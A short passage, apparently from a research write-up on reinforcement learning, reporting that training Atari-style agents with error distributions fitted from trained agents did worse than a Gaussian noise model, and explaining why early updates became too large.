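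A more realistic noise model did not help. For each game, Van der Vaart fitted a distribution to a trained agent's errors and used it in place of the Gaussian to train a new agent. The full posterior now beat the sharpened one in three games, as it should in theory, but both earned much less reward than with the Gaussian, and in the fourth game neither learned anything. The fitted distributions had sharp peaks at zero, while an untrained network makes large errors, so the first updates could be very large. For Breakout, the Gaussian that worked best had a standard deviation of 1.6, far larger than a trained agent's typical errors.
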